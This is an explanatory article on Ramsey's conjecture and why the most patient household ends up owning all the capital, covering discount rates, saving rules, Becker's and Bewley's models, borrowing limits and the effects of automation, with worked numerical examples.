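# Selection for patience: why the least impatient agent ends up owning most capital

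## Discounting, saving and Ramsey's conjecture

Selection for patience is the tendency of wealth to pass, over time, to whoever cares most about the future. In the simplest growth models with secure property, the household that discounts the future least ends up with all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages. Economists trace this result to the last page of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), by the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. His argument is only a few hundred words long and proves less than many later readers have supposed.

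### Reasons for wanting things sooner

The discount rate, or rate of time preference, is the yearly rate at which an agent marks down future wellbeing merely because it is later. Economists write it as ρ, and in this literature patience means only a low ρ. Suppose something will bring a person 100 units of wellbeing in 30 years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, those units count today for 100/1.01³⁰, or about 74. At 5%, they count for about 23. If the wait is a century, they count for about 37 at 1% and less than 1 at 5%.

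Ramsey illustrated the idea with a rate of about three-quarters of one per cent, at which wellbeing loses half its weight every hundred years. He preferred a rate of zero for a nation planning its savings because discounting, he wrote, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". When he did allow discounting, he kept the rate constant so that successive generations would have the same preferences. If the people of 1928 had discounted the next fifty years at a high rate and later years at a low one, they would have weighed the year 2000 against 2050 at the low rate, while people alive in 2000, following the same rule, would have used the high rate.

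People also want things sooner for reasons other than impatience, such as expecting to be richer later. An extra pound is worth less to somebody who already spends a great deal, and economists call the measure of how fast its value falls the curvature of utility, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more pound; when γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. So a person with logarithmic utility whose consumption grows by 2% a year will value next year's pound about 2% less than this year's, even if their discount rate is zero, meaning that they don't mind when their wellbeing comes.

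Ramsey developed the distinction between discounting money and discounting wellbeing. Anyone who can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate r must value £1 now and £(1 + r) next year equally, because they can exchange one for the other. Everyone in this position therefore discounts money at r, however they feel about the future. Their discount rates for wellbeing can still differ, which affects whether they plan for their spending to rise or fall over the years. An experimenter who asks people to choose between £100 today and £110 next year may therefore learn more about their access to credit than about their patience.

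The other reason is that people fear they will die before they can enjoy a future good. In *Statement of Some New Principles on the Subject of Political Economy* (1834), the economist John Rae observed that sailors and soldiers are prodigal, while people in healthy climates and safe occupations are frugal. But he thought the danger of dying explained only part of what he saw. Even if both were equally certain to arrive, he argued, almost anyone would see a good today as very different in importance from the same good twelve years away, a difference that reflects pure impatience.

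It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether people discount the future because they are impatient or because they might die or have their savings confiscated. For a saver who cares about nobody else, a 1% yearly risk of death has nearly the same effect on plans as an extra percentage point of ρ. Over time, though, medicine and law can reduce the risk of death or confiscation without changing a person's impatience. Rae also noticed that affection makes the risk of death matter less to savers, because parents who save for their children do not count the savings as lost if they die early.

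### Capital and the interest rate

Capital is anything people can own and accumulate that helps produce output, such as machines, buildings and computers. The interest rate r is the yearly return on capital after depreciation. In Ramsey's model, it equals what one more unit of capital would add to the country's yearly income, and it falls as capital accumulates because people build the most useful machines and buildings first.

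Whether an agent saves depends on how the interest rate r compares with its discount rate ρ. Ramsey showed that along the best plan, the value of an extra unit of consumption falls at the rate r − ρ. If r is 3%, an agent with a discount rate of 1% saves today and consumes more each year. An agent with a discount rate of 5% starts with high consumption, which then falls towards subsistence. It spends its capital, then borrows until it can only just stay alive after paying the interest.

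Whether people save therefore depends on the returns available to them as well as on their character. Rae had already observed that English artisans who never thought of saving at home began to accumulate property when they moved to North America, where returns were higher. In his account, their character had not changed.

### What Ramsey argued

Most of Ramsey's paper concerns a nation with a single set of preferences, but near the end he imagined families that each have their own constant discount rate and live forever, or at least plan as if they did. He assumed that some finite income gives a family all the enjoyment it could possibly have, which he called bliss, and that a family cannot survive below some lower income.

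Suppose now that this society has settled down, with the interest rate constant at r. A family whose discount rate is below r wants its consumption to keep rising. If the consumption is constant all the same, the family must already have reached bliss. A family whose discount rate is above r wants its consumption to keep falling, so it must already be at subsistence. Apart from the odd family whose discount rate exactly equals r, no position in between can last. The country's income therefore has to satisfy

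total income = (families with ρ below r) × (bliss income) + (all other families) × (subsistence income).

Ramsey's paper ends with society split in two, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". This claim is now called Ramsey's conjecture. For illustration, he put bliss at £5,000 a year for a family, in a table whose lowest income was £150. If £150 is subsistence and ten of a country's 100 families are patient, those ten would receive 79% of its total income of £63,500.

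Ramsey's upper class contains every family with a discount rate below the interest rate r, and these families can differ a good deal in patience because they stop saving once they reach bliss. In the modern version, which has no bliss point, patient families keep accumulating capital and r keeps falling. It drops below the discount rate of one family after another until only the most patient still has a reason to hold capital. Hayashi (2020) says that all but the most patient household economically "perish" as the interest rate falls, regardless of their earnings or initial wealth.

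The status of the claim has also changed since Ramsey, who reasoned only about constant paths. In a footnote, he assumed that every family was already in equilibrium, reasoning that one family's saving could keep offsetting another's borrowing only by "an extraordinary accident". He worked out what a resting point would have to look like, but did not show that an economy starting elsewhere would reach it. For the simpler case in which everyone has the same discount rate, he warned that the approach to equilibrium might take centuries or never finish.

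Later economists have mostly read the passage as a forecast. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (2015), notes that this part of the paper has received little attention and credits it with showing that inequality will increase until the patient own all the capital. However, the 1928 text does not describe such a path over time. Robert Becker proved the first version of the conjecture in 1980, and proofs of other versions followed. The name has also come to refer to the outcome itself. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, use "Ramsey conjecture equilibrium" for any steady state in which only the most patient agents own capital, and contrast it with steady states in which others own some too.

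Just before the famous passage, Ramsey considered a society in which nobody cares about heirs. Each person starts working life with nothing, saves when young if ρ is below r, and spends all their savings on an annuity before dying. The patient own more than the impatient on average, but no fortune outlasts its owner, so no class gains lasting control of the capital. The division into two classes therefore depends on families passing on both their capital and their patience indefinitely.

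### Rae and Fisher

Rae had described the economic mechanism almost a century earlier. He called patience the "effective desire of accumulation", meaning a willingness, strong enough to prompt action, to give up a present good for a greater one later. He reasoned that within any society, people whose desire is weaker than average will gladly sell what they own to people whose desire is stronger. A field that will yield crops for fifty years is worth little to an owner who gives little weight to the later harvests, so the market price looks generous. Through a series of bargains that each seller thinks good, those below the average "are gradually reduced to poverty".

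Unlike his successors, Rae took the interest rate as a measure of a whole society's thrift. He reported that at the height of Dutch frugality the government borrowed at 2% and private borrowers at 3%, while rates in ancient Rome ran from 12% to 50%. In his account, savers and spendthrifts balance each other, so the average character of the population determines the return on capital. He does not seem to have asked how that average changes, when weighted by wealth, as spendthrifts sell their property to savers. If these transfers continue until the spendthrifts have nothing left, the weighted average moves towards the character of the savers, and the interest rate should move with it.

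The American economist Irving Fisher made a similar argument two years after Ramsey. In *The theory of interest* (1930), he wrote that landowners who place a low value on the future will sell or mortgage their land, and durable property will "gravitate into the hands of those who have the opposite trait". He attributed much of this to the loan market. If people lived as hermits, unable to borrow or lend, they would find it far harder to build up a fortune or run through one, and wealth would be more evenly distributed. With a loan market, "The improvident sink like lead to the bottom", and Fisher thought that they and their children would have difficulty rising again.

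In Ramsey's model a family's discount rate never changes, but Fisher believed that people become more impatient as they get poorer, so that impatience causes poverty, which causes more impatience. This makes the sorting faster. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a survey finding that impatient people are poor doesn't by itself show which came first. Fisher thought that whole populations were poor without being extravagant, simply because they had to consume all they produced.

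### Ownership and reproduction

Two processes can favour some discount rates over others. In selection through ownership, wealth shifts toward agents who reinvest more. This doesn't require anyone to die or have children, so when Hayashi writes that a household "perishes", its members may still be healthy and earning a wage. In selection through reproduction, a preference becomes common because the agents who hold it leave more descendants or copies.

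Capital accumulation and reproduction can favour different degrees of patience. A patient family might raise one heir in each generation and keep its estate whole, while the members of an impatient family raise three children each and sell their land to pay for it. If the children take after their parents, after five generations the impatient line has 243 members and the patient line has one, who owns all the land. Which trait has done better depends on whether we count people or land. Where wealth pays for offspring or copies, the two processes can reinforce each other if the owners choose to spend it that way. Biologists and economists have worked out separately which discount rates reproduction favours.

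Selection through ownership matters most for an agent that does not compete to accumulate capital. Some agents discount the future so steeply that they soon stop accumulating. A household may do this by temperament, and an AI system might do it by design, if its makers hoped that a steep discount rate would keep it from amassing resources. But the discount rate restrains only the agent that has it, and the thrifty are, in Rae's phrase, "the natural recipients" of whatever the prodigal let go.

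Suppose a thousand agents share an economy in which r is 4%, and 999 have a discount rate of 5% while one has a rate of 1%. The 999 run down their capital and the patient agent buys it, without anyone seizing property or breaking a contract. If the 999 consume capital faster than the patient agent can replace it, capital becomes scarcer. In Ramsey's model this raises r, so the patient agent earns more on each unit. The average discount rate is almost exactly 5%, but it is very little help in predicting who will own the capital in the end. Raising the average by making the 999 more impatient would only make them sell faster.

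## How a gap in discount rates becomes a gap in wealth

A patient owner gains on an impatient one a little every year, much as a bank account that pays 4% gains on one that pays 2%. If everyone follows a simple rule for how an agent should spread its consumption over time, and has the same curvature of utility, then how fast the patient agent pulls ahead depends only on that curvature and the gap between discount rates, not on the interest rate.

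### The saving rule

Suppose an agent can consume one more unit today, or invest it at the interest rate r and consume 1 + r more units next year. Ramsey derived his equation for saving from this choice, with the year shrunk to an instant. If the extra unit is worth more to the agent today, it should invest less. If the 1 + r units next year are worth more, it should invest more. It has found its best plan when the two are worth the same:

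value of an extra unit today = (1 + r) × (value of an extra unit next year) / (1 + ρ).

Dividing by 1 + ρ accounts for impatience. Rearranging the equation gives Ramsey's result that the value of an extra unit falls by about r − ρ a year. If r is 5% and ρ is 1%, it falls by about 4% a year.

The agent brings this about by consuming more next year than this year. How much more depends on γ. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra unit falls by about γ%. To get a fall of 4%, an agent with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) must therefore let its consumption grow by 4%, and an agent with γ = 2 needs growth of only 2%. In general,

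growth of consumption = (r − ρ)/γ.

Economists call this saving rule the Euler equation. Agents whose utility has high curvature choose flatter consumption paths, because being much richer later does little to make up for being poorer now.

Now take two agents with the same curvature who earn the same interest rate, and let their discount rates be ρ₁ for the patient one and ρ₂ for the impatient one. The ratio of the patient agent's consumption to the other's grows at the difference between their growth rates:

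(r − ρ₁)/γ − (r − ρ₂)/γ = (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/γ.

The interest rate appears in both terms and cancels. This holds even if the rate is 2% one year and 12% the next, for whatever reason, provided that both agents earn it.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, get the same result without using an interest rate. They study traders who can exchange claims on consumption at every future date, and compare how much one more unit of consumption is worth to each of two traders. Both traders face the same prices, so if they also agree about the odds of future events, the ratio of these values changes over time only because their discount rates differ. Starting wealth affects the level of the ratio but not how fast it changes.

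The cancellation requires both agents to have the same curvature γ. If one agent has γ = 1 and the other has γ = 2, a higher interest rate raises the first agent's growth by twice as much as the second's. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) found that curvature then helps determine who survives.

### Two owners

Suppose two owners have no wages and live on their capital. Each starts with £1 million and has logarithmic utility. The patient owner has a discount rate of 1% and the impatient owner 3%.

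An owner like this spends the fraction ρ of its wealth each year. By the saving rule, its consumption grows at r − ρ, so if it spends a constant fraction of its wealth, its wealth must grow at r − ρ too. Wealth earns r, so that fraction must be ρ. A higher interest rate doesn't change the fraction, because under logarithmic utility two effects offset each other exactly. Each pound saved buys more future consumption, which encourages saving, but the owner is also richer over its whole future, which encourages spending now.

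So in the first year the patient owner spends £10,000 and the impatient owner spends £30,000. If r is 5%, both have an income of £50,000, so the patient owner ends the year with about £1.04 million and the impatient owner with about £1.02 million. The patient owner now has 50.5% of their combined wealth. This lead is small, but the ratio of the patient owner's wealth to the impatient owner's keeps growing by 2% a year.

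If the patient owner begins with a share s of the wealth, its share after t years is

1 / (1 + ((1 − s)/s) × e^(−(ρ₂ − ρ₁)t/γ)).

A patient owner who starts with half the wealth has 90% after about 110 years, 99% after about 230 and 99.9% after about 345. Each additional 9 in that percentage takes about another 115 years, which is how long something growing at 2% a year takes to become ten times as large. The curve is symmetrical, so a patient owner who starts with only 1% of the wealth needs about 230 years to reach half and another 230 to reach 99%.

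The impatient owner spends more than the patient one for the first 55 years. At that point, with an interest rate of 5%, each spends £90,000 a year, and the patient owner has three-quarters of the wealth. Hayashi points out that if two households start with equal capital and equal earnings, neither would want to swap plans with the other at the start. The impatient owner gets the early consumption it wanted. Hayashi is less comfortable with the result when the "household" is a family, because the descendants who end up poor did not choose to be born to an impatient ancestor.

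The impatient owner need not become poor in absolute terms. If r is 5%, its wealth grows at 2% a year and reaches £9 million after 110 years, while the patient owner's reaches £81 million. If r is 2%, its wealth shrinks by 1% a year to about £330,000 over the same period, while the patient owner's grows to £3 million. The impatient owner has 10% of the total in both cases, because a higher interest rate raises both owners' wealth by the same proportion.

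Higher curvature (γ) slows the divergence in wealth. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* gives the general formula for the fraction of wealth an agent should spend each year, which is r − (r − ρ)/γ. For γ = 2, this is half of r plus half of ρ. At an interest rate of 5%, the patient owner spends 3% of its wealth and the impatient owner spends 4%. Their discount rates are two points apart, but their spending rates are only one point apart, so each stage takes twice as long.

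A small gap in discount rates slows the growth of the wealth gap more. If the discount rates are 1% and 1.2%, each stage takes ten times as long as in the original example.

| Discount rates and curvature | From 50% to 90% | From 50% to 99% | From 50% to 99.9% | From 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3%, γ = 1 | 110 years | 230 years | 345 years | 230 years |
| 1% and 3%, γ = 2 | 220 years | 460 years | 690 years | 460 years |
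| 1% and 1.2%, γ = 1 | 1,100 years | 2,300 years | 3,450 years | 2,300 years |

In the last row, an owner who had half the wealth in about 270 BC would be reaching 99% around now, if all the heirs had kept the same discount rate and nobody had taken their property. It is hard to think of a family that has met both conditions. The most patient owner can therefore get almost everything "in the long run" even if wealth shares barely change in any period a historian would study. For the process to matter within a few lifetimes, discount rates have to differ persistently by whole percentage points.

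### When faster growth speeds up the process

Faster economic growth tends to raise the return on capital, so one might expect it to make fortunes diverge faster. In the standard model where every family has the same discount rate, the interest rate settles at r = ρ + γg, where ρ is the discount rate, γ is the curvature of utility and g is the economy's growth rate. In *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), the economist Thomas Piketty gave the example of a 3% discount rate, a curvature of 2 and 1% growth, which together give an interest rate of 5%. With the same discount rate and curvature, 5% growth would give an interest rate of 13%.

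A higher interest rate r makes the two owners' saving rates more alike but does not change how fast their fortunes diverge. Both save a larger share of their income when r rises, and the impatient owner, who was saving less, increases its share by more. Ramsey worked out that an agent with constant curvature and a constant interest rate should save a fixed proportion of its income from capital, equal to (r − ρ)/(γr). With logarithmic utility and r at 5%, the patient owner saves 80% of its income and the impatient owner 40%. With r at 20%, they save 95% and 85%.

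Now suppose the owners don't optimise, but save 80% and 40% of their income out of habit, whatever the interest rate r. If an owner saves a fraction s of the income from their capital, their wealth grows at s × r. At an interest rate of 5%, this gives growth rates of 4% and 2%, the same as for the optimisers. At 20% it gives 16% and 8%, so the gap widens from two percentage points to eight.

| Interest rate | Optimising owners: years until the patient one has 90% | Owners who save 80% and 40% of income: years until the thriftier one has 90% |
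|---|---|---|
| 5% | 110 | 110 |
| 10% | 110 | 55 |
| 20% | 110 | 27 |

Whether faster growth speeds up selection through ownership therefore depends on whether agents reconsider their saving when returns change. We couldn't use data from only one interest rate to tell which owners do this.

Both assumptions are in current use. Economists in a tradition that goes back to Nicholas Kaldor and Luigi Pasinetti in the 1950s and 1960s assign fixed saving propensities to capitalists and workers, or to profits and wages. Michl, in *Capitalists, Workers, and Thomas Piketty's Capital in the 21st Century*, uses a growth model of this kind to reinterpret the gap between r and g as a measure of how much capitalists consume. In Piketty's example, capital earns 5% and grows by 1%, so its owners must be consuming the other 4%. Two recent models of automation also use fixed propensities. In *Simulating a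 Post-Automation Economy* (2026), people consume a large part of their labour income and a small part of their capital income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also ties saving to the source of income, so automation changes total saving by changing where income comes from.

Selection favours the thrifty, though, only if particular people keep saving more than others with the same kind of income. If saving depended only on the source of income, two owners who both live on capital would save the same fraction, and their shares would never change. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, wealth concentrates at the top because some people persistently earn higher returns than others.

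Trammell and Patel assume this in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation. They argue that once almost all income comes from investments, people who persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, will pull further and further ahead. They also expect interest rates to be many times higher than 5% in such an economy. If their high savers save fixed fractions of income, high interest rates will make the divergence very fast. At an interest rate of 50%, the owners who save 80% and 40% would reach a 90/10 split in 11 years. If the high savers are optimisers with equal curvature, they will still pull ahead, but no faster than today.

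Whether people optimise or save a fixed fraction also determines how much a dispute about AI and interest rates matters. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the expectation of very advanced AI should raise real interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer, or to be dead, have less reason to save. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The wealth gap between two optimisers with equal curvature and the same returns doesn't depend on who is right. The dispute matters much more for fixed-fraction savers, though the effect on them depends on the return on whatever they own. In the second model, shares come to earn over 20 percentage points more than safe assets on average, so a fixed-fraction saver who held shares could still expect to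 pull ahead quickly.

There is some evidence against the crudest fixed saving rule, in which people save a constant share of income after allowing for depreciation. *Is Piketty's Second Law of Capitalism Fundamental* compares this rule with two other accounts of how a country's saving responds when growth slows. Under this rule, as growth goes to zero, people would eventually have to save all of their gross income, which is absurd. Optimal saving fits the American data reasonably well, and so does the textbook model, in which people save a constant share of income before depreciation. This doesn't settle the matter for the two owners. With constant saving before depreciation, a higher return still widens the gap between a thrifty owner and a spendthrift. The data are also for a whole country, whose total saving could look optimal while many individual savers followed a habit.

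### The agent that spends nothing

An owner who spends nothing and reinvests everything accumulates wealth at rate r, the fastest rate possible without borrowing or finding a better investment. This owner's wealth grows faster than that of any owner with logarithmic utility, by exactly the other owner's discount rate. If the two start with equal wealth, the owner who spends nothing holds 90% of their combined wealth after 73 years when the other is the impatient owner of the example, and after 220 years when the other is the patient one.

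With logarithmic utility, this agent is the limiting case of patience, with a discount rate of zero, because the fraction spent is ρ. With higher curvature, an agent that doesn't discount still spends some of its income. By Ramsey's formula, it saves 1/γ of its income from capital, which is half if γ = 2. It cares as much about the year 3000 as about today, but it expects to be very rich by then, so it consumes some of its income now. In the table Ramsey used as an illustration, a family with £500 a year and no impatience should save about £300 and live on the remaining £200 or so. He thought this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

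The perfectly patient agent with γ = 2 therefore grows more slowly than the agent that spends nothing. If r is 5%, the patient agent consumes 2.5% of its wealth every year and grows at 2.5%, while the non-spender grows at 5%. From an equal start, the non-spender holds 90% of their combined wealth after 88 years. If r is 20%, this takes only 22 years, because the patient agent then consumes 10% of its wealth every year. So faster growth does speed up selection in this case, even though one of the two agents is an optimiser.

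An agent might accumulate capital and never spend it because its utility function has low curvature. Consider an agent with γ = 0.5 and a discount rate of 1%, facing an interest rate of 5%. The formula for its spending gives minus 3% of wealth, which is meaningless because this agent has no best plan. Extra consumption loses its value so slowly that, whatever date the agent picks to consume its wealth, it would do better to wait and consume more later. If it acted on this reasoning every year, it would never consume anything.

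Other agents might delay spending because somebody else is already funding what they care about. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studied funders with different discount rates who want to fund the same public good. In the simplest settings, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later. The impatient funders have the advantage of moving first, because they can spend all their own money early and leave the patient funders to pay for the later years. Until the patient funders start spending, though, their fund grows at the full interest rate.

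The motive for saving doesn't affect how fast wealth grows. A miser who loves owning things, or a trust whose deed forbids it to spend, would accumulate wealth just as fast as a patient agent. Blume and Easley make this point about saving and investing in general. They compare behavioural rules to phenotypes, the traits an organism displays, and preferences to the genes behind them, because markets can only redistribute wealth according to what traders do. In the models they survey, a trader who saves the largest fraction of its wealth, and spreads its investments in proportion to the true odds, eventually owns everything. It doesn't need to be patient, or even to have preferences. Patience is selected for because it is one cause of low spending.

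A law could slow such an agent down by making it spend. American foundations must generally pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel suggest that a minimum spending rate for individuals would stop those inclined to save a lot from outgrowing everyone else. In the two-owner example, a 2% minimum would double the patient owner's spending without affecting the impatient owner's, which halves the gap and doubles every waiting time. A 5% minimum would force both to spend at the same rate and freeze their shares. Trammell and Patel think 5% would be close to meaningless at the interest rates they expect after automation. That is clearly true of a foundation's absolute growth, but its share of total wealth depends on how much other owners spend. Owners with logarithmic utility and low discount rates would still spend less than 5%, so the foundation would grow more slowly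 than they do at any interest rate. At an interest rate of 50%, owners with γ = 2 would spend more than a quarter of their wealth each year, and the foundation would easily overtake them.

Finally, suppose several agents spend nothing. Each one's wealth grows at r, so their shares relative to one another stay the same. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), a study of competing investors who learn at different speeds, states the general principle that relative wealth depends on the accumulated differences in growth rates. Two non-spenders who start with 70 and 30 units will still hold wealth in a 70 to 30 ratio after a thousand years, at any interest rate, though together they will own far more than the spenders. An agent who already spends nothing cannot gain by becoming more patient, so starting wealth decides the division, along with luck and any persistent difference in returns.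 Trammell and Patel's list of who would inherit a fully automated economy begins with those who start out richest, ahead of the most patient.

### What wages change

The two owners had only their capital, so an owner who lost their share of the wealth also lost their share of consumption. Most people also earn wages. According to Trammell and Patel, capital owners in developed countries have historically received between 20 and 40% of national income. If the most patient people owned all the capital in such a country, the other 60 to 80% of income would still go to workers.

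Impatient workers can keep consuming their full wages only if they cannot borrow against them. Suppose a family has logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 3%, no capital and a wage of £30,000 a year forever, and the interest rate r is 2%. If it can borrow freely, its future wages are worth £30,000/0.02, or £1.5 million. It spends 3% of this, or £45,000, in the first year, and borrows £15,000 to do so. From then on its consumption falls by 1% a year. After about 40 years it consumes less than its wage, and after 110 years it consumes £15,000 and has debts of £1 million, on which it pays £20,000 a year in interest. The patient lender has in effect bought two-thirds of the family's future wages. Hayashi's finding that the consumption of the impatient falls towards zero whatever they earn assumes that households can borrow in this way.

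Real lenders are unlikely to agree to this, since children don't usually inherit debts that exceed the estate. If nobody will lend to the family, it can't consume more now and less later, though it would still like to. It spends its £30,000 every year, owns nothing, and from the 41st year onwards consumes more than it would have if it could borrow.

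## Why the most patient household ends up with all the capital

Both families in the last example took an interest rate of 2% as given. In a whole economy, the interest rate depends on the amount of capital, which depends on how much households save. The economist Robert Becker modeled such an economy in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). He found only one steady state, a position in which capital, prices and consumption no longer change. In that position, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

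### Becker's economy

Becker kept Ramsey's families and gave each a wage. Firms hire workers and rent capital in competitive markets, so a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. As in Ramsey's model, the interest rate r falls as capital accumulates. Wages rise because the workforce is fixed, so each worker has more equipment.

Becker also ruled out borrowing, so a household's capital cannot fall below zero and nobody can spend future wages today. An impatient family therefore keeps its wage, whereas in Ramsey's version it sinks to subsistence. Becker's version has no bliss point.

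### The only interest rate that can last

Suppose the most patient household has a discount rate of 3%, the next most patient has 4%, and the rest have higher rates. By the saving rule, a household wants its consumption to grow when r is above its discount rate and to shrink when r is below it.

If r is 5%, the two most patient households both want to consume more each year than the year before. To do so they have to accumulate capital, which pushes r down. Once r drops below 4%, the second household stops saving, but the first keeps saving. So the economy can't settle at any interest rate above 3%.

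If r is 2%, which is below everyone's discount rate, every household that owns capital spends some of it, so the total shrinks and r rises. So r can't settle below 3% either. The capital can't run out altogether, because the return on the last few machines would be high enough to make almost anyone save.

That leaves an interest rate of 3%. At this rate the most patient household is content to keep its capital constant and consume all its income. The household with a discount rate of 4% would rather consume more now and less later, so it spends more than it earns and sells capital to cover the difference. Once it has nothing left to sell, it consumes its wage, and the same happens to all the other households.

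Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, condense the proof into one condition. In a steady state, every household h must satisfy

r ≤ ρₕ, with r = ρₕ if the household owns any capital.

If the household with a discount rate of 4% owned any capital in the steady state, r would have to be 4%. The most patient household, whose discount rate is 3%, would then keep saving, so the economy would not be in a steady state. The same argument rules out ownership by any other less patient household, so the most patient household must own all the capital, and r must be 3%. Because returns diminish, only one quantity of capital earns exactly 3%, so the steady state is unique.

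The other households' discount rates don't affect the result. If the lowest rate is 3%, a household with a rate of 3.1% ends up with nothing, just like one with a rate of 30%. The curvature of utility (γ) doesn't affect it either, because curvature governs how fast consumption changes, and in a steady state consumption is constant. If two households tied for the lowest rate, the steady-state condition would allow any division of the capital between them, and the actual division would depend on the path the economy took to the steady state.

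Becker's households take the interest rate r as given, as a small saver would, which looks odd when one household owns all the capital. That household would surely notice that its own saving was driving down its return, and might save less. The assumption makes more sense if the "household" stands for thousands of equally patient families, none of which owns enough to affect r.

### A hundred households

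Suppose the economy has 100 households. A third of output goes to the owners of capital and two-thirds goes to workers, who all earn the same wage. Each year 5% of the capital wears out, and the lowest discount rate is 3%.

In the steady state, capital must earn 8% a year before depreciation, of which 5% replaces what wears out and 3% goes to its owner. Capital's income is a third of output and 8% of the capital stock, so the stock is worth 0.333/0.08, or about 4.2 years of output. Replacing worn-out capital takes 21% of output each year and leaves 79% for consumption.

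The owner earns 3% a year on capital worth 4.2 years of output, which comes to 12.5% of a year's output. It also earns a wage of 0.67% of output, so it consumes about 13% of output in total. Each other household consumes only its wage of 0.67%, about a twentieth as much. But together, the 99 households without capital consume 66% of output, which is 83% of all consumption.

Wealth in this economy is as unequal as it can be without debt, but households that own nothing do most of the consuming. If the same capital were divided equally, every household would consume 0.79% of output. A household that starts with an equal share and loses all of it ends up consuming 16% less.

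The owner's 12.5% doesn't depend on the number of households. In an economy of a million households, a single owner would consume nearly 190,000 times as much as any other household, but the others together would still account for about 84% of consumption.

The other households also benefit from the owner's patience. If the most patient household had a discount rate of 2% instead of 3%, it would keep accumulating until r fell to 2%. With the usual Cobb–Douglas production function, in which capital always receives a third of output, output and wages would both be about 7% higher in the long run. The owner would have more capital but would consume about 17% less than an owner with a rate of 3%, because each unit of capital would earn much less.

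### When labour earns less

The 99 households do fairly well only because firms pay for labour. If the labour share falls and the other assumptions stay the same, the steady state is very different.

| Labour share | Capital, in years of output | Owner's consumption, % of output | Each other household's consumption, % of output | The 99's share of all consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4.2 | 13 | 0.67 | 83% |
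| 1/2 | 6.3 | 19 | 0.50 | 72% |
| 1/5 | 10.0 | 30 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 1/10 | 11.3 | 34 | 0.10 | 23% |
| 1/100 | 12.4 | 37 | 0.01 | 3% |

The owner's consumption never rises much above 37% of output, because most of capital's earnings go to replacing worn-out capital. But the consumption of the other 99 households shrinks towards zero, so the owner's share of all consumption approaches 100%.

These are shares of output, and output would probably change too. If automation cut the labour share from two-thirds to a tenth but multiplied output by ten, wages would rise by half. The 99 would be better off, although the gap between their incomes and the owner's would be much wider.

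If production needed no labour, Becker's argument would no longer work. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much, so the return on capital would not fall as capital accumulated. If that return were above 3%, the most patient household would go on accumulating forever, and the economy would keep growing instead of levelling off. Everyone would live on capital alone, like the two owners considered earlier, so the less patient households' share would keep shrinking but never reach zero.

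### When households can pledge their wages

In *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015) relaxed the no-borrowing constraint step by step. In their model, a household can borrow up to the present value of its next N periods of wages, where N is any whole number.

The steady state still has r equal to the lowest discount rate, and the economy has the same capital, output and total consumption as before. But every household except the most patient borrows as much as it can and stays at the limit. It spends its whole wage on repaying old loans and lives on the new borrowing that this makes possible. Each year, one more future wage comes within its borrowing limit, the one it will earn N years later. So it consumes the present value of that wage:

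consumption = wage / (1 + r)ᴺ.

With the 100 households and an interest rate of 3%, this gives the following results.

| Years of wages a household can pledge | Impatient household's consumption, % of its wage | Owner's share of all consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 17% |
| 10 | 74 | 38% |
| 30 | 41 | 66% |
| 50 | 23 | 81% |
| 100 | 5 | 96% |

At 30 years, each impatient household owes almost 20 times its annual wage. The most patient household's loans to the others are then worth about three times as much as all the machines and buildings in the country. Becker and colleagues take this as support for Fisher's view that the loan market moves wealth from impatient people to patient ones.

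As N grows without limit, the economy approaches one with complete markets, in which people can trade any future income today. Truman Bewley analysed that case in *An integration of equilibrium theory and turnpike theory* (1982). According to Mitra and Sorger, he proved that every household except the most patient consumes nothing after some finite date. This requires marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, to stay finite as consumption falls to zero. With logarithmic utility it grows without limit, so these households' consumption would shrink towards zero without ever reaching it.

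The table compares steady states, so it leaves out the years in which an impatient household was running up its debts and consuming more than its wage. Given its own preferences, the household may have been better off borrowing, so the table does not show that it would prefer a ban on borrowing.

In both Becker's result and Bewley's, the most patient household ends up with all the capital, but the results differ in what happens to everyone else's wages. Impatient households keep their wages if lenders can't enforce claims on future labour, as in Becker's model, but eventually lose them to lenders if such claims are enforceable, as in Bewley's.

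### Whether the economy gets there

Like Ramsey, Becker described only the steady state. Other economists found that whether an economy starting elsewhere would reach it depends on whether time in the model passes in steps or continuously.

Becker's model divides time into periods. In 1987, Becker and the mathematician Ciprian Foias proved that in such models every household except the most patient must keep running out of capital, however long the economy lasts. As long as an impatient household owns capital, it follows the saving rule, so its consumption falls relative to the most patient household's. If it kept some capital forever, its consumption would eventually approach zero. But it earns a wage and would be better off spending that wage.

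This doesn't imply that the household's capital stays at zero. *Equilibrium Dynamics with Many Agents* (Becker, 2006) reports an example by Michael Stern in which impatient households keep regaining capital, so their holdings don't approach zero in the long run. *On Ramsey equilibrium* (Becker, Dubey and Mitra, 2014) gives an example in which even the most patient household runs out of capital infinitely often. The paper calls this "a strong refutation" of the claim that the most patient household must end up owning everything.

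Becker and Foias also found economies that never reach a steady state, even though the most patient household owns all the capital. These economies can cycle when more capital means less total income for its owners. If capital is scarce this period, its return is so high that the owners have plenty to save. Next period capital is abundant, and its return falls so far that the owners have little to save, which makes capital scarce again.

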